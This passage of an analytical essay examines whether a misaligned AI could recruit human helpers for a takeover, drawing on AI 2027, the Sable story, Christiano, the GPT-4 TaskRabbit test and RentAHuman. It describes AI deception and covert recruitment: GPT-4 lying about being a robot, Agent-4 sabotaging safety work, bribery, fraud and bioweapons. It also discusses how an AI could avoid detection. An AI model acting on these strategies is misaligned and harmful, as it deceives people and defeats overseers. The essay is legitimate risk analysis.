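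The number of AI workers in Karnofsky's argument would not by itself give them the same advantage in physical work. Hundreds of millions of them could produce an enormous amount of software, research and money and still have to wait months for a utility to connect the power.

### A few people in the right places

The best reply is that an AI may not need many people who know or suspect anything. Some kinds of help can become more valuable without more helpers. The person who signs for ten servers can sign for 10,000 if there is enough money. A contract with a construction firm brings in the firm's whole workforce without the AI having to recruit any of them. An AI could also rent space in a commercial data center, where the operator's staff would install and repair the machines. It would then need only one customer of record, though the operator could cut the power.

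A helper's position matters as much as money. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that a loss of control could begin with one person deliberately releasing a capable AI without safeguards. An employee with access to an AI company's models could do this in an afternoon, but gig workers without that access couldn't do it, however many there were. Ord's dictators also relied on position, since a ruler with a few loyal generals doesn't need to persuade each soldier.

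This reply works well for contracts, purchases and access, but less well for force. In the simplest scenario in *Superintelligence Strategy*, an AI hacks humanoid robots, uses them to spread bioweapons, and then slowly rebuilds the infrastructure under its own control. Hendrycks and colleagues add that other plans could rely less on robotics. A few deceived people might conceivably replace the robots in the attack, but not in the rebuilding, which would need a large workforce after the AI had killed or disabled most of the potential workers. An AI that still needed human labor would therefore probably have to capture a government or an army instead of destroying it. To do that, it would need a few people at the top, and the people below them would have to keep following orders.

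## The view that depending on people slows or exposes a takeover

An AI needs people to follow its instructions whether it captures a government or rents a warehouse, and skeptics consider this a serious weakness. The journalist Timothy B. Lee has argued much of their case in his newsletter, Understanding AI, and in his debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk. Lee accepts that software can hire people, but he thinks building the means to conquer the world takes so much slow, visible human work that someone would notice and stop it.

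The case is based on four problems: speed, incentives, know-how and secrecy. An AI could solve one and still fail because of another.

### People work at human speed

In a comment on Understanding AI, Lee assumed that Karnofsky's AIs had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million online workers, then asked how they would build an army. Almost everywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. On a deserted Pacific island, the AIs would avoid these officials but would have to build a port and an airport before starting on the factory, and thinking faster would not shorten any of these delays.

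Lee's caution comes partly from his reporting. Six years before the debate with Cotra, he visited a university where sidewalk delivery robots already worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and Lee can't say exactly why.

In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lee adds that living things, wars and elections are too complex for anyone to predict in detail. Even a very intelligent planner eventually has to try something and see what happens. If hired technicians run the experiments, each one takes as long as ordinary laboratory work. Twenty rounds of two-week experiments would take 40 weeks, even if the AI interpreted every result instantly. This delay also increases the risk of replacement that Shulman described.

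One reply is that AIs could get far more out of the same workers. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold before robots improve. They multiply three rough factors: a doubling from giving workers constant advice through cameras and microphones, a tripling from better-run firms, and another doubling from office workers moving to manual jobs. The estimate is conjecture extrapolated from the gap between today's average and best workers and firms, and they call their work a rough research note. A covert AI would also miss the last doubling, which requires much of the workforce to have already changed jobs.

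Higher output wouldn't remove every delay either, because of Trammell's point that some steps have to wait for others. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* describes intelligence and physical work as complements, so having more of one makes the other more valuable. Once every available builder is busy, better planning adds less and less.

### Hired people have their own interests

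In *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet. They would have to manage all their staff on Earth remotely. Economists study a milder version of this difficulty, the principal-agent problem. A principal pays an agent to do a job but cannot fully see what the agent knows or does, and the two want different things. Here the AI is the principal and the hired person is the agent.

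The first problem is hiring, because an anonymous employer offering strange jobs probably attracts a disproportionate number of people who are desperate, careless or planning to disappear with the money. Economists call this adverse selection.

Once the AI has hired people, it has to stop them from shirking, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose that doing a job properly takes effort that a worker values at $100, and that the AI catches careless work a quarter of the time and pays only when it finds no fault. A careful worker gains the payment minus $100, while a careless one gains three-quarters of the payment on average, so being careful is worthwhile only if the payment is at least $400. In general, the minimum payment is *c*/*p*, where *c* is the dollar value of the effort and *p* is the chance of catching carelessness. If the AI catches only one careless job in 20, it has to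 offer $2,000. An AI with stolen millions could afford that, but high pay for a simple errand might make the worker suspicious.

Ordinary employers can rely on promotions, references and the courts to keep workers honest, but an AI running a secret project can't sue a courier who keeps the parcel. A helper who works out what is going on can also demand more money. Helpers also quit, sometimes halfway through a job.

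Honest workers make mistakes too, and secrecy makes this worse. A technician who has been told a false story about what a machine is for might follow a nonsensical instruction that they could otherwise have spotted, or improvise in a way that suits the false purpose and ruins the real one.

Powerful helpers cause a different problem because they might keep power for themselves. Lee points out that the physicists and codebreakers who helped the Allies win the Second World War did not gain much political power. Their governments controlled the resources needed to use their discoveries, so Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge. Likewise, a general who seized a country with an AI's advice might keep control of it, which would be a human coup rather than an AI takeover.

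Close supervision by copies of the AI is the best reply to the shirking problem. If cameras and constant checks caught careless work 95% of the time, the minimum payment in the example would fall to about $105. But as at the server site, wiring is easier to check than chemistry. Supervision also can't make anyone stay, and having to wear a camera all day could drive people away. The cameras exist, but it is still mostly conjecture that they would make strangers a dependable covert workforce.

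### Know-how that nobody has written down

In the debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning it is learned through practice and hard to put into words. Lee admits that he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

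Tacit knowledge belongs to people, which gives an AI a reason to want their help, but this argument undermines the idea that any willing helper would do. An AI that needs chips would need particular engineers, who already have good jobs and are more likely than a gig worker to notice that a request is odd.

Cotra replied that companies could train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, or that AIs could become such good learners that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee questioned whether automation would be profitable, since chip factories might not run much faster without people. Cotra answered that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, so there is pressure to build more factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he suspected that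 they were hard to build elsewhere because of the shortage of experts.

*The AI industrial explosion part 5*, an essay on automating heavy industry, goes further and argues that remote office work also depends on tacit knowledge, so an AI that can do all remote office work must already be good at acquiring such knowledge.

Both replies are predictions about future AIs. The training route seems more plausible, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to record what their experts do. Trial and error would be hard for an AI still in hiding, since a chip factory's owners would notice a run of ruined wafers. After a takeover, the AI could fail more often, but only while its existing chips lasted.

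Workers' location matters as well as their knowledge, because some jobs have to be done on site. Lee gives the examples of mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but if a mine in Chile supplies something essential, a person has to be there to do the rest. An AI therefore couldn't gather all the workers it needs in one guarded town.

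*The AI industrial explosion part 5* suggests how much work this might be. In an economy stripped down to making more robots and chips, about a third of the labor requires movement and manual dexterity. Half of that is factory work, 32% is outdoor work, and 18% is maintenance and repair, so about a sixth of all the labor is hands-on work outside routine production. The essay's author guesses that today's machines, controlled by human-level AI, could do all but a few percent of tasks, and that better equipment design would shrink that remainder. This informed guess doesn't fully answer Lee, because a few percent of the labor could still require a person within reach of every mine and cable route.

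### Every helper is a possible witness

Lee thinks an AI would struggle to recruit enough skilled people to build killer robots, because they would work out what they were making and some would tell the government. Many small workshops might escape notice, but he expects them to produce mainly small arms, and a global war also requires heavy equipment, which has to be built at larger sites.

Helpers can also get advice from other AIs. Lee argues that a rogue AI would face humans assisted by other AIs almost as capable as itself. This also applies to individual workers. A technician who finds the instructions strange could show them to a rival company's chatbot and ask what they are for. This protection would fail if the chatbot were colluding with the rogue AI, which is one reason the dispute about collusion between AIs matters here.

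A reader of Understanding AI replied that an AI wouldn't need loyal conspirators if it could take over systems whose instructions people already follow. Workers in an Amazon warehouse pick and pack whatever items the computer lists, so a hijacked warehouse could send goods anywhere without their knowing. Faked phone calls might then persuade the recipients to assemble and release small drones. Lee liked the examples but had trouble seeing how an AI would get from swarms of consumer drones to ruling the world. He seems right that the scenario leaves out most of the steps to a takeover, though the warehouse workers, like the laboratory staff in Yudkowsky's scenario, wouldn't know of anything suspicious to report.

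Governments might also provide the secrecy. Lee claims that any non-state actor building a top-tier military would get caught, but this leaves out states. If the United States and China each feared that the other would win a race to advanced AI, they might build fortified research sites with their own power supplies and isolated staff. Misaligned AIs running inside such a site would have something like Karnofsky's headquarters without recruiting anyone. The staff would be used to secrecy and might explain away odd behavior as part of a classified project. This is political speculation, but it is probably the most serious gap in the argument from witnesses.

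An AI whose plot fails could try again if it or a copy survives. However, each failure that people discover could bring tighter monitoring, new laws and more safety research, which would make the next attempt harder. Some skeptics expect AIs that want to take over to appear well before AIs that can, and expect the early failures to serve as warnings. Human help could make such warnings more common by tempting weaker AIs to act sooner. The argument depends on people responding properly, and Greenblatt was not sure they would.

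### People might refuse to go on

After seizing power, the AI still needs people to turn up for work. Cotra asked Lee about a future in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do unskilled physical work exactly as an AI directs. Lee thought such a society was possible in theory, but that it would need far more people than the thousand she suggested. He doubted that people would put up with it, adding "I hope they wouldn't".

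As that remark suggests, this is partly a hope. A general strike might well defeat an AI that could not run its own power stations. But each electrician would have a family to feed, and one who stayed home alone would achieve little and would lose wages or be punished. Workers would have to organize, possibly while the AI controlled their phones. They might also disagree about whether a hostile AI was in control, especially if it ruled through a familiar government.

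### What the three views disagree about

The views that technology makes helpers unnecessary, that human-level AI with helpers is enough, and that helpers are a liability differ on several matters of fact:

- How easily can an AI recruit people, including those with scarce skills or access? Yudkowsky's scenario needs one such person and Karnofsky's needs several, while skeptics expect the most useful people to be the hardest to get.
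- How much can helpers see before they become suspicious, and how often do they report it to someone who acts? Lee's argument requires both the report and the response.
- How long can a person or company hold leases, accounts and permits for an AI before an official asks who is really in charge? This matters most for the AI headquarters.
- How good is the work that people do under an AI's direction? If a novice with an earpiece can match a specialist, the argument from tacit knowledge loses much of its force.
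- How many people does an AI need at each stage, and in how many places? Cotra thinks upkeep could eventually take only thousands, Lee expects many more, and Yudkowsky expects the AI's machines to need none.

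## Which steps published scenarios give to people

Several writers have now described an AI takeover in detail from start to finish, which requires deciding who pays for the servers and who builds the factories. Their scenarios show where people who take the danger seriously expect an AI to need human help, and how hard they expect it would be to get, though the scenarios aren't evidence of what would happen.

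### Building the factories in the open

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs come to do most of its research during 2027. One of them, Agent-4, is misaligned. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging safety work and thinking about takeover, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the ending where AI takes over, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

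Agent-4 has no reason to escape or hire anyone, and doesn't, because OpenBrain lets it design its successor, Agent-5. It secretly builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins authority by being extremely useful to officials and making sure they see reassuring evidence. In 2028 it convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans production and officials waive the usual rules. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who lost their jobs to AI come to build the factories for very high pay, following Agent-5's detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

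From then on, people matter less and less. The American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace deal under which a jointly designed AI replaces them both, supposedly for everyone's benefit. In mid-2030 that AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

The takeover in *AI 2027* has a huge number of human helpers, and hardly any of them are keeping a secret. Lee expects workers to alert the government when they realize they are building weapons for an AI, but in this scenario the government wants the weapons, so the workers have nobody to alert. The AI only has to hide its goals, which construction workers are in no position to see.

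Kokotajlo told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the story needs so much manual labor because AI companies are trying to automate AI research first. He therefore expects superintelligence to arrive while most people outside those companies still work much as they do today, so the AI would have to start with the human economy. It could hire people who know nothing about construction and coach each of them by phone, using them as a kind of "moist robot".

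Kokotajlo bases his estimate of the speed on how quickly countries converted their factories in the Second World War, and guesses that superintelligences could do this about five times faster. Part of his reasoning is that if Elon Musk can build up industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk, and so at least four times as fast as the others. This argument relies heavily on Musk's companies, and Kokotajlo admits that nobody has real data on the question.

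### Recruiting in secret

The scenario in the middle chapters of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more covert. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from Galvanic, the company that made it. It uses some mix of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing power to get 2,000 chips to run on. Copies of it take freelance jobs, using AI-generated video to pass as people in interviews. They befriend isolated people, supply criminals with sophisticated software, and use a human intermediary to put advanced robots in a remote barn. To get access to biology laboratories, Sable bribes researchers, funds questionable labs abroad, and promotes laboratory robots and software that would let AI take part in experiments.

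Sable aims to weaken humanity before a rival AI appears, but it needs people to run the infrastructure it depends on. It therefore designs a virus that gives people 12 types of cancer. The virus emerges from an institute in San Francisco, where a researcher says he was trying to make a beneficial virus that his AI had suggested. Existing drugs treat only eight of the cancers, so patients need individual cures, and people turn to Sable's public version to design them, which lets Sable choose whom to save.

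A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and the shortage of workers ends all resistance to automation. When the cancers come back, factories produce androids to replace the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself. It becomes superintelligent and builds molecular machines that make human technology obsolete.

Until that last step, Sable isn't smart enough to redesign itself without changing its goals. Its story therefore tests the substitution claim better than *AI 2027*, in which workers build factories for Agent-5, an AI far smarter than any human that needs people for physical work until it has robots. Sable relies on people for money, laboratory access and cover as well as physical work, because it can't yet invent ways to do without them.

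Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a takeover requires this phase, however. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path. They could have gone almost directly from Sable's training to superintelligence, but they thought such a fast story would feel less plausible. Sable therefore has helpers partly to make the story easier to follow and believe.

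In 2026, 80,000 Hours' video channel, AI in Context, retold the story with an AI closer to current ones. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that this Sable reasons in ordinary language and runs as many separate copies, whereas the book's Sable thinks in strings of numbers as a single mind spread across 200,000 chips. The channel wanted to show that a dangerous situation might not require a major breakthrough in how AIs work. It doesn't mention giving the new Sable any extra human help. A version that did would have been interesting, since the substitution claim is about human help making up for lower AI capability.

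### Handing over control in advance

In Christiano's scenario, people hand over control long before any AI rebels. He thinks this will happen gradually as the world gets harder for humans to follow. As people understand less about decisions, they judge AIs more by outcomes and rely more on other AIs to spot bad behavior.

In Christiano's scenario, an AI needs other AIs as allies. One that rebels alone will lose, because the others will stop it or warn people. If it expects enough of them to join in, rebelling becomes a reasonable choice, and each new rebel makes success look more likely to the rest. Christiano compares this to a human revolt or coup. He suggests that a war between humans could set it off, since people would find it harder to notice strange behavior and respond. People help the AIs only by having built a world where this can happen, and possibly by fighting such a war.

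| Job | *AI 2027* | Sable | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and servers | OpenBrain and its investors provide them | Theft, fraud, blackmail and freelance work | AIs already run data centers and investment firms |
| Laboratory and construction work | Paid workers, then robots | Bribed or misled researchers, an intermediary with a barn, then androids | AIs that already run factories and robots |
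| Authority | An oversight committee, politicians and generals | Almost none at first; the plague later ends resistance to automation | Society as a whole, before anything goes wrong |
| Force | Biological weapons and drones | A virus released through a researcher | AIs that already handle policing and war |
| Upkeep afterwards | Robots | Surviving workers and androids, then molecular machines | Mostly AIs and their robots |
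| Do the helpers know? | Almost none do | Some know they are breaking the law, but they needn't know about the takeover | No |

None of these stories relies on people who want an AI to rule. Even the criminals and bribed researchers could believe they were working for other humans, as could the single helper in Yudkowsky's older mail-order scenario. Karnofsky's headquarters scenario, however, allows for allies who know what they are joining.

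### If people refused

Each human step has some substitute, but some steps are much harder to replace than others. In the table below, only the first outcome comes from a published scenario. The others are inferences from how the scenarios work.

| Human step | What the AI would need instead | Effect of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The committee keeps Agent-4 running | Greater persuasive skill, or an escape before the shutdown | The takeover fails in the alternative ending |
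| Officials give Agent-5 more authority | Blackmail, better arguments or more time | Slows, and fails if they shut it down |
| Workers build the first robot factories | Robots that can build factories | Slows |
| Generals let AI control weapons | A weapon of its own, such as a pathogen | Takes another path |
| An intermediary looks after Sable's robots | Another intermediary, or hacked robots elsewhere | Takes another path |
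| Researchers give Sable laboratory access | An automated laboratory | Takes another path, perhaps a slower one |
| Survivors of the plague keep working | Enough androids before the virus spreads | Slows if Sable waits, and could fail if it doesn't |
| Society hands its factories and police to AIs | Robots and weapons that people don't supply | Slows, perhaps by many years |

The committee vote is the most interesting case because AI 2027 also has an ending in which it goes the other way. With two votes changed, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, uses the time for safety research, and aligns its AIs. This ending is weak evidence that two votes could prevent a takeover, because the team wrote it by assuming an acceptable outcome and looking for the smallest change that could plausibly produce it, as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours. He thinks it shows humanity getting quite lucky. Agent-4 also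 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity by the time of the vote, so it might have had ways to resist a shutdown.

In the scenario, the construction workers would be too late to prevent the takeover by refusing to work. *AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future, and the special economic zones open in 2028. Agent-5 has more or less seized control through officials before it hires any builders. It needs the workers to hold control without depending on humanity forever.

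A labor shortage could still delay it considerably. Kokotajlo and his coauthors estimate that an autonomous economy in the zones would double in about a year. If refusals left the AI with an eighth of the industrial base it would otherwise have had, it would need three doublings, or about three years, to catch up. The delay could be longer, since the zones won't be autonomous until the robots exist. People might discover Agent-5's goals in those three years, but by then they might be unable to do much about them.

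Sable's surviving workers would find it hardest to refuse, because in this story the data centers that run Sable also design the cancer treatments. Lee hoped that people would not put up with life under an AI's direction, but here a general strike would kill the strikers' families. Sable never has to threaten anyone, because people who don't know it caused the plague would see keeping its servers running as a medical emergency. An openly hostile AI that coerced people would probably provoke much more resistance.

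### Early people and late robots

In the stories of OpenBrain and Sable, people act mostly in the early steps and machines in the late ones. Christiano puts the human contribution even earlier, in the years before any AI rebels. Greenblatt's scenario follows the same pattern, since people make the robot army before the AIs turn it against them.

Some of this pattern follows from the endings the writers chose. A story that ends in human extinction will have robots by the end, because the AI has to be self-sufficient by then. Cotra cites *AI 2027* as a case where a misaligned AI becomes self-sufficient partly by manipulating people into providing the infrastructure. If an AI instead wanted to rule a living population, people could staff the power stations indefinitely. The Sable story comes closest to this, but its humans and androids work side by side only temporarily.

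Published scenarios differ in how fully they explain why people cooperate. *AI 2027* gives a fairly detailed explanation for officials, who fear that China, a few months behind, will overtake them and who have already decided that Agent-4 is probably safe. A summary of the scenario notes that deploying the AI widely is easy because *AI 2027* assumes "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". Investors expect to get rich, and workers need jobs.

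Kokotajlo and his coauthors also claim that the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This seems plausible for persuasion, since officials who want to win a race don't need much persuading to continue it. But it doesn't show that an AI with only a lobbyist's abilities could succeed. Officials trust Agent-5 because its advice is better than anyone else's and its factory designs are generations ahead. A less capable AI would have to earn that trust some other way.

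In *AI 2027*, some 10,000 people protest in Washington, OpenBrain's approval rating is far below zero, foreign governments demand a pause, and most Americans favor negotiating with China. None of this changes the US government's course. Governments sometimes ignore public opinion on national security, but this scenario requires the government to keep ignoring it despite mass unemployment and a leaked memo about a rogue AI. The government's persistence is probably the most doubtful piece of human cooperation in the scenario, and it involves far fewer people than the building work.

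The Sable story explains less about why any given person helps. Its plausibility comes from Sable trying so many things that one researcher turning down a bribe hardly matters. But a researcher could also report the bribe, which might start an investigation, and Sable makes many such approaches. SuperSummary's account mentions nobody who reports one.

Christiano says people have an economic reason to hand things over to AIs, because AIs will be good at the work and their use could grow very quickly. He says his conclusions are speculative and puts the chance of these outcomes in the tens of percent.

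### Whether many steps make a takeover unlikely

A scenario with many human steps seems to need many things to go right. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that if the scenario depends on eight independent conditions, each with a 5% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion. Marcus was mainly considering technical advances and political choices, but the same arithmetic applies to helpers. If a takeover needs an investor, a landlord, a chemist, a general and a power engineer, any one of them might refuse.

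Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a story is only an example. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, also from the online supplement, they agree that any detailed guess about the future is likely to be wrong, but say that Sable has many options and the plot arbitrarily follows one of them. They suggest other beginnings, including one in which AI spreads gradually through the economy until AIs acting together could push humans aside. This is close to Christiano's scenario. Christiano likewise told his audience that almost any single part of his account could be removed and some risk would remain.

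This is a good reply to a calculation about one exact sequence of events. If a step can happen in *k* independent ways, each with probability *p*, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a sequence of five steps, where each way of doing a step has a 50% chance of working, the whole sequence succeeds 3% of the time if there is one way to do each step and 51% of the time if there are three.

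Alternatives help much less when each one is unlikely to work. Even if there were three ways to do each of Marcus's eight steps, each with a 5% chance of working, the chance of completing all eight would be less than one in a million. However, 5% is far too low for many of the human steps. Well-paid construction jobs attract workers all the time, and wealthy customers can usually rent servers. The number of human steps in a scenario is therefore a poor guide to its probability. *AI 2027* involves millions of workers, whose cooperation is easy to believe, but also a handful of officials whose cooperation is harder to believe.

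The bigger problem with the reply is that the alternatives aren't independent. Sable's bribes, fraudulent jobs and human intermediaries all depend on strangers failing to notice or report something odd, so all three could fail together if AIs are bad at handling people who become suspicious. A public scandal about one AI hiring people for crimes would make the next recruit, and possibly the bank, more wary.

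The simple formula also leaves out the risk that a covert attempt is exposed. Suppose each approach to a possible helper succeeds with probability *s*, exposes and ends the plot with probability *e*, and otherwise achieves nothing, so the AI tries someone else. Even with unlimited people to ask, the AI's chance of getting help before exposure is *s*/(*s* + *e*). If one approach in ten succeeds and one in 50 exposes the plot, the AI gets through a single step 83% of the time and five such steps 40% of the time. If exposure is as likely as success, it gets through five steps only 3% of the time.

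An AI with enough time and many people to approach can overcome ordinary refusals, but not frequent reports to someone who acts on them. Agent-5 largely avoids the risk of being reported because its helpers work openly for a government, while Sable takes that risk with every bribe. None of the scenarios gives a figure for how often strangers would accept such offers or how often an offer would lead to exposure.

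## Whether AI agents can hire people for physical tasks

The fictional Sable finds somebody to bribe or hire whenever it needs a physical task done. Evidence about how real strangers respond to an AI employer comes mainly from a 2023 safety test and an online marketplace that opened in February 2026. In both cases, people did, or at least applied for, small jobs for an AI, but humans did more of the organizing than the headlines suggested.

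### The TaskRabbit test

The safety report that OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023 described the model asking a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether GPT-4 was a robot, and GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. Many people took this to mean that an AI had met an obstacle and decided to hire a human. Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) remarked that with some cash and TaskRabbit, "apparently anything is possible".

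ARC Evals' own transcript, *The TaskRabbit example*, is less dramatic. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, was testing whether a model could gather resources and copy itself. In the prompt, it told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, that it wanted an account with a service that solves them for a fee, and that its task was to hire a human to open the account. ARC Evals also gave GPT-4 a TaskRabbit login, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 therefore didn't come up with the idea of hiring someone, and it didn't have to solve the problems of identity and payment that Patel raised with Shulman.

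GPT-4 couldn't operate a browser. A researcher typed and clicked for it, described each page to it in text, and was fairly forgiving when its commands were ambiguous.

Within those limits, GPT-4 did a reasonable job as an employer. It wrote an advertisement offering $20, picked a worker from a list and answered the worker's questions. The worker opened the account within six minutes of receiving the details. But logging in brought up another CAPTCHA, and GPT-4 planned to hand it to a second copy of itself, which could not have seen it either. A researcher replaced this plan with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

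GPT-4 then asked the worker for help and had an answer 14 minutes later. The site responded with another puzzle, and the worker then asked about robots. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) correct the popular version of this story in *AI Finds A Way*, pointing out that the model itself chose to lie. The worker sent a second answer and got five stars and a tip. But the puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 returned to the login page, and the researcher ended the test.

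Dharna and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was already competent at social manipulation. One excuse, given to a friendly worker who had already been helping for an hour, is weak evidence for that. The test is better evidence that someone doing a small paid job may not check carefully who is paying. It is also an example of interface friction, since the last step plausibly failed because a person took longer to answer than the website allowed.

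Current models can browse the web themselves, so a researcher would not need to do this for them if the test were repeated. But the researcher also gave GPT-4 a hint when its plan had gone wrong, and nobody knows whether GPT-4 would have recovered without it.

### A marketplace built for agents

RentAHuman lets AI agents hire people directly. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes it as a bare-bones version of freelance sites like Fiverr and Upwork. People list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can use a software connection to search these profiles, post a job and pay. The site holds the money until the agent approves the work.

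*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) is the first study of the site. It covers all 303 job listings that were publicly visible on February 20, about two weeks after the launch. Two people independently read each listing and decided whether it raised a security concern and, if so, which kind. Their agreement on whether a listing raised a concern was strong, at 0.86 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

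About a third of the listings, 99 of them, came through the software connections and the rest through the ordinary website. Mehta and Deshkumar call this third a lower bound, because a bot that operates a browser looks like a person. It is a lower bound on posting by software, but it could easily overstate how often an AI decided to hire someone, because a person can write a script that posts jobs or tell an agent exactly what to post, as the paper acknowledges. One account posted 20 listings with a typical gap of 28 seconds, which is too fast for someone typing but easy to do with a simple script.

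The median job paid $25 per worker, and more than a third paid under $10. The highest price was $1,000, excluding two joke listings. A typical listing attracted 29 applications, so workers were not scarce.

The share of abusive listings is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, such as flagging requests to create accounts in bulk, and these caught 52 listings, or 17.2%, with one false alarm. But they sort the abuse into six categories whose counts add up to only 35 listings, or just under 12%:

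| Kind of abuse | Listings |
|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information about places and people | 12 |
| Creating fraudulent accounts | 8 |
| Impersonating someone professionally | 4 |
| Manipulating social media | 5 |
| Abusing referral bonuses | 5 |
| Getting past login security | 1 |

Some of these were also fairly harmless. The largest category includes calls to a public library about its opening hours, and the coders flagged a request to bring a cold soft drink to someone at a door in Barcelona. Krook quotes what seems to be the same advertisement, in which an agent asks for a Pepsi for "my human David". But the same category also contains a request to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person, so not all of it should be dismissed.

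Workers would have had trouble telling who was behind a listing, because the site labeled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including every one posted through a software connection. This labeling would make it easier for an AI to recruit unwitting helpers, since it wouldn't need to lie as GPT-4 did.

### Sign-ups and finished jobs

RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch. Its figure had reached 776,000 by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), and its home page advertised more than 787,000 profiles in early December. Most of the growth therefore came from the first burst of publicity.

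These figures count people who filled in a form. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles in the site's first days, when it claimed over 70,000 registered humans. The home page gives no number for completed jobs. *RentAHuman*, the company's profile by Y Combinator, a startup investor that backs it, lists revenue of $20,000 a month after two weeks. That is about four cents per user, and the profile doesn't show how much of it came from paid work.

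The listings are a better measure of how much hiring took place. A single listing can have places for hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings in the February study offered 12,049 places in total. Mehta and Deshkumar report that only 0.8% of these places were filled, though a count elsewhere in their paper implies about 2.4%. The label "completed" is weak evidence that anyone was hired, because 35 of the 37 listings with that label had no worker assigned.

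The researchers suspect that some posters get people to do the work as part of their application and then never pay. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked, submitted a screenshot, and heard nothing back. This could be a common trick, but one unpaid application is weak evidence, and a poster who changed their mind might also close a listing as "completed".

YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, took a second snapshot on May 31. Of 779 genuine job listings, 378 required physical action, and posters had already cancelled 404. The site now labeled 72 listings as coming from an agent or bot and 676 as coming from a human, though nobody outside the company can verify these labels. Three-quarters of the listings labeled agent or bot asked for physical action, compared with 45% of the human-labeled ones. This fits the idea that agents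 hire people mainly for what software can't do, but the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, so the difference could be chance.

RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, confirmed to Pérez Colomé (2026, *Hire a human*) that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. YeckehZaare found one listing on one rival site and none on another, and a check in August found little more.

YeckehZaare counted advertisements but couldn't see whether anyone did the work. The best public evidence on that comes from a handful of individual jobs. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days on the site in February and earned nothing. Things had improved somewhat by October.

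| Job | Pay offered | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a parcel | $40 | 30 people applied, but it was still undone after two days | Landes |
| Listen to a podcast and post about it | $10 | Rogers applied and got no reply | The Decoder |
| Deliver flowers to Anthropic for an AI startup | $110 | Rogers hesitated, and the agent sent ten messages in 24 hours | The Decoder |
| Hold a sign in Budapest for two hours | $70 | Someone did it | Pérez Colomé |
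| Walk in circles outside Porto City Hall for ten minutes | €9 | Someone did it and nobody explained why | Pérez Colomé |

The Budapest sign said that an AI had hired its holder, but a Hungarian artist trying out the site had posted the job. Within weeks of the launch, holding signs like this in public had become the site's usual job, according to Futurism's *Liberation Day*. These jobs show that the payment system can work. They also advertise the idea of AI employers, and someone might agree to one for fun.

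The walk in Porto is more relevant to the substitution claim. A stranger followed exact instructions for a small fee without knowing the purpose, and apparently didn't need to know it. The job was harmless and public, so they had little reason to refuse.

RentAHuman seems to be short of serious employers, not workers. An AI with money could be a serious employer, so the low number of finished jobs doesn't show that it would fail to find workers. But its listings would be easy to notice on a site with so few others. Two people read every visible listing in February, and journalists have searched the site for strange ones since. An AI that wanted to avoid attention would do better on a large, dull freelance site where thousands of ordinary customers post similar errands.

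### Borrowed abilities and divided responsibility

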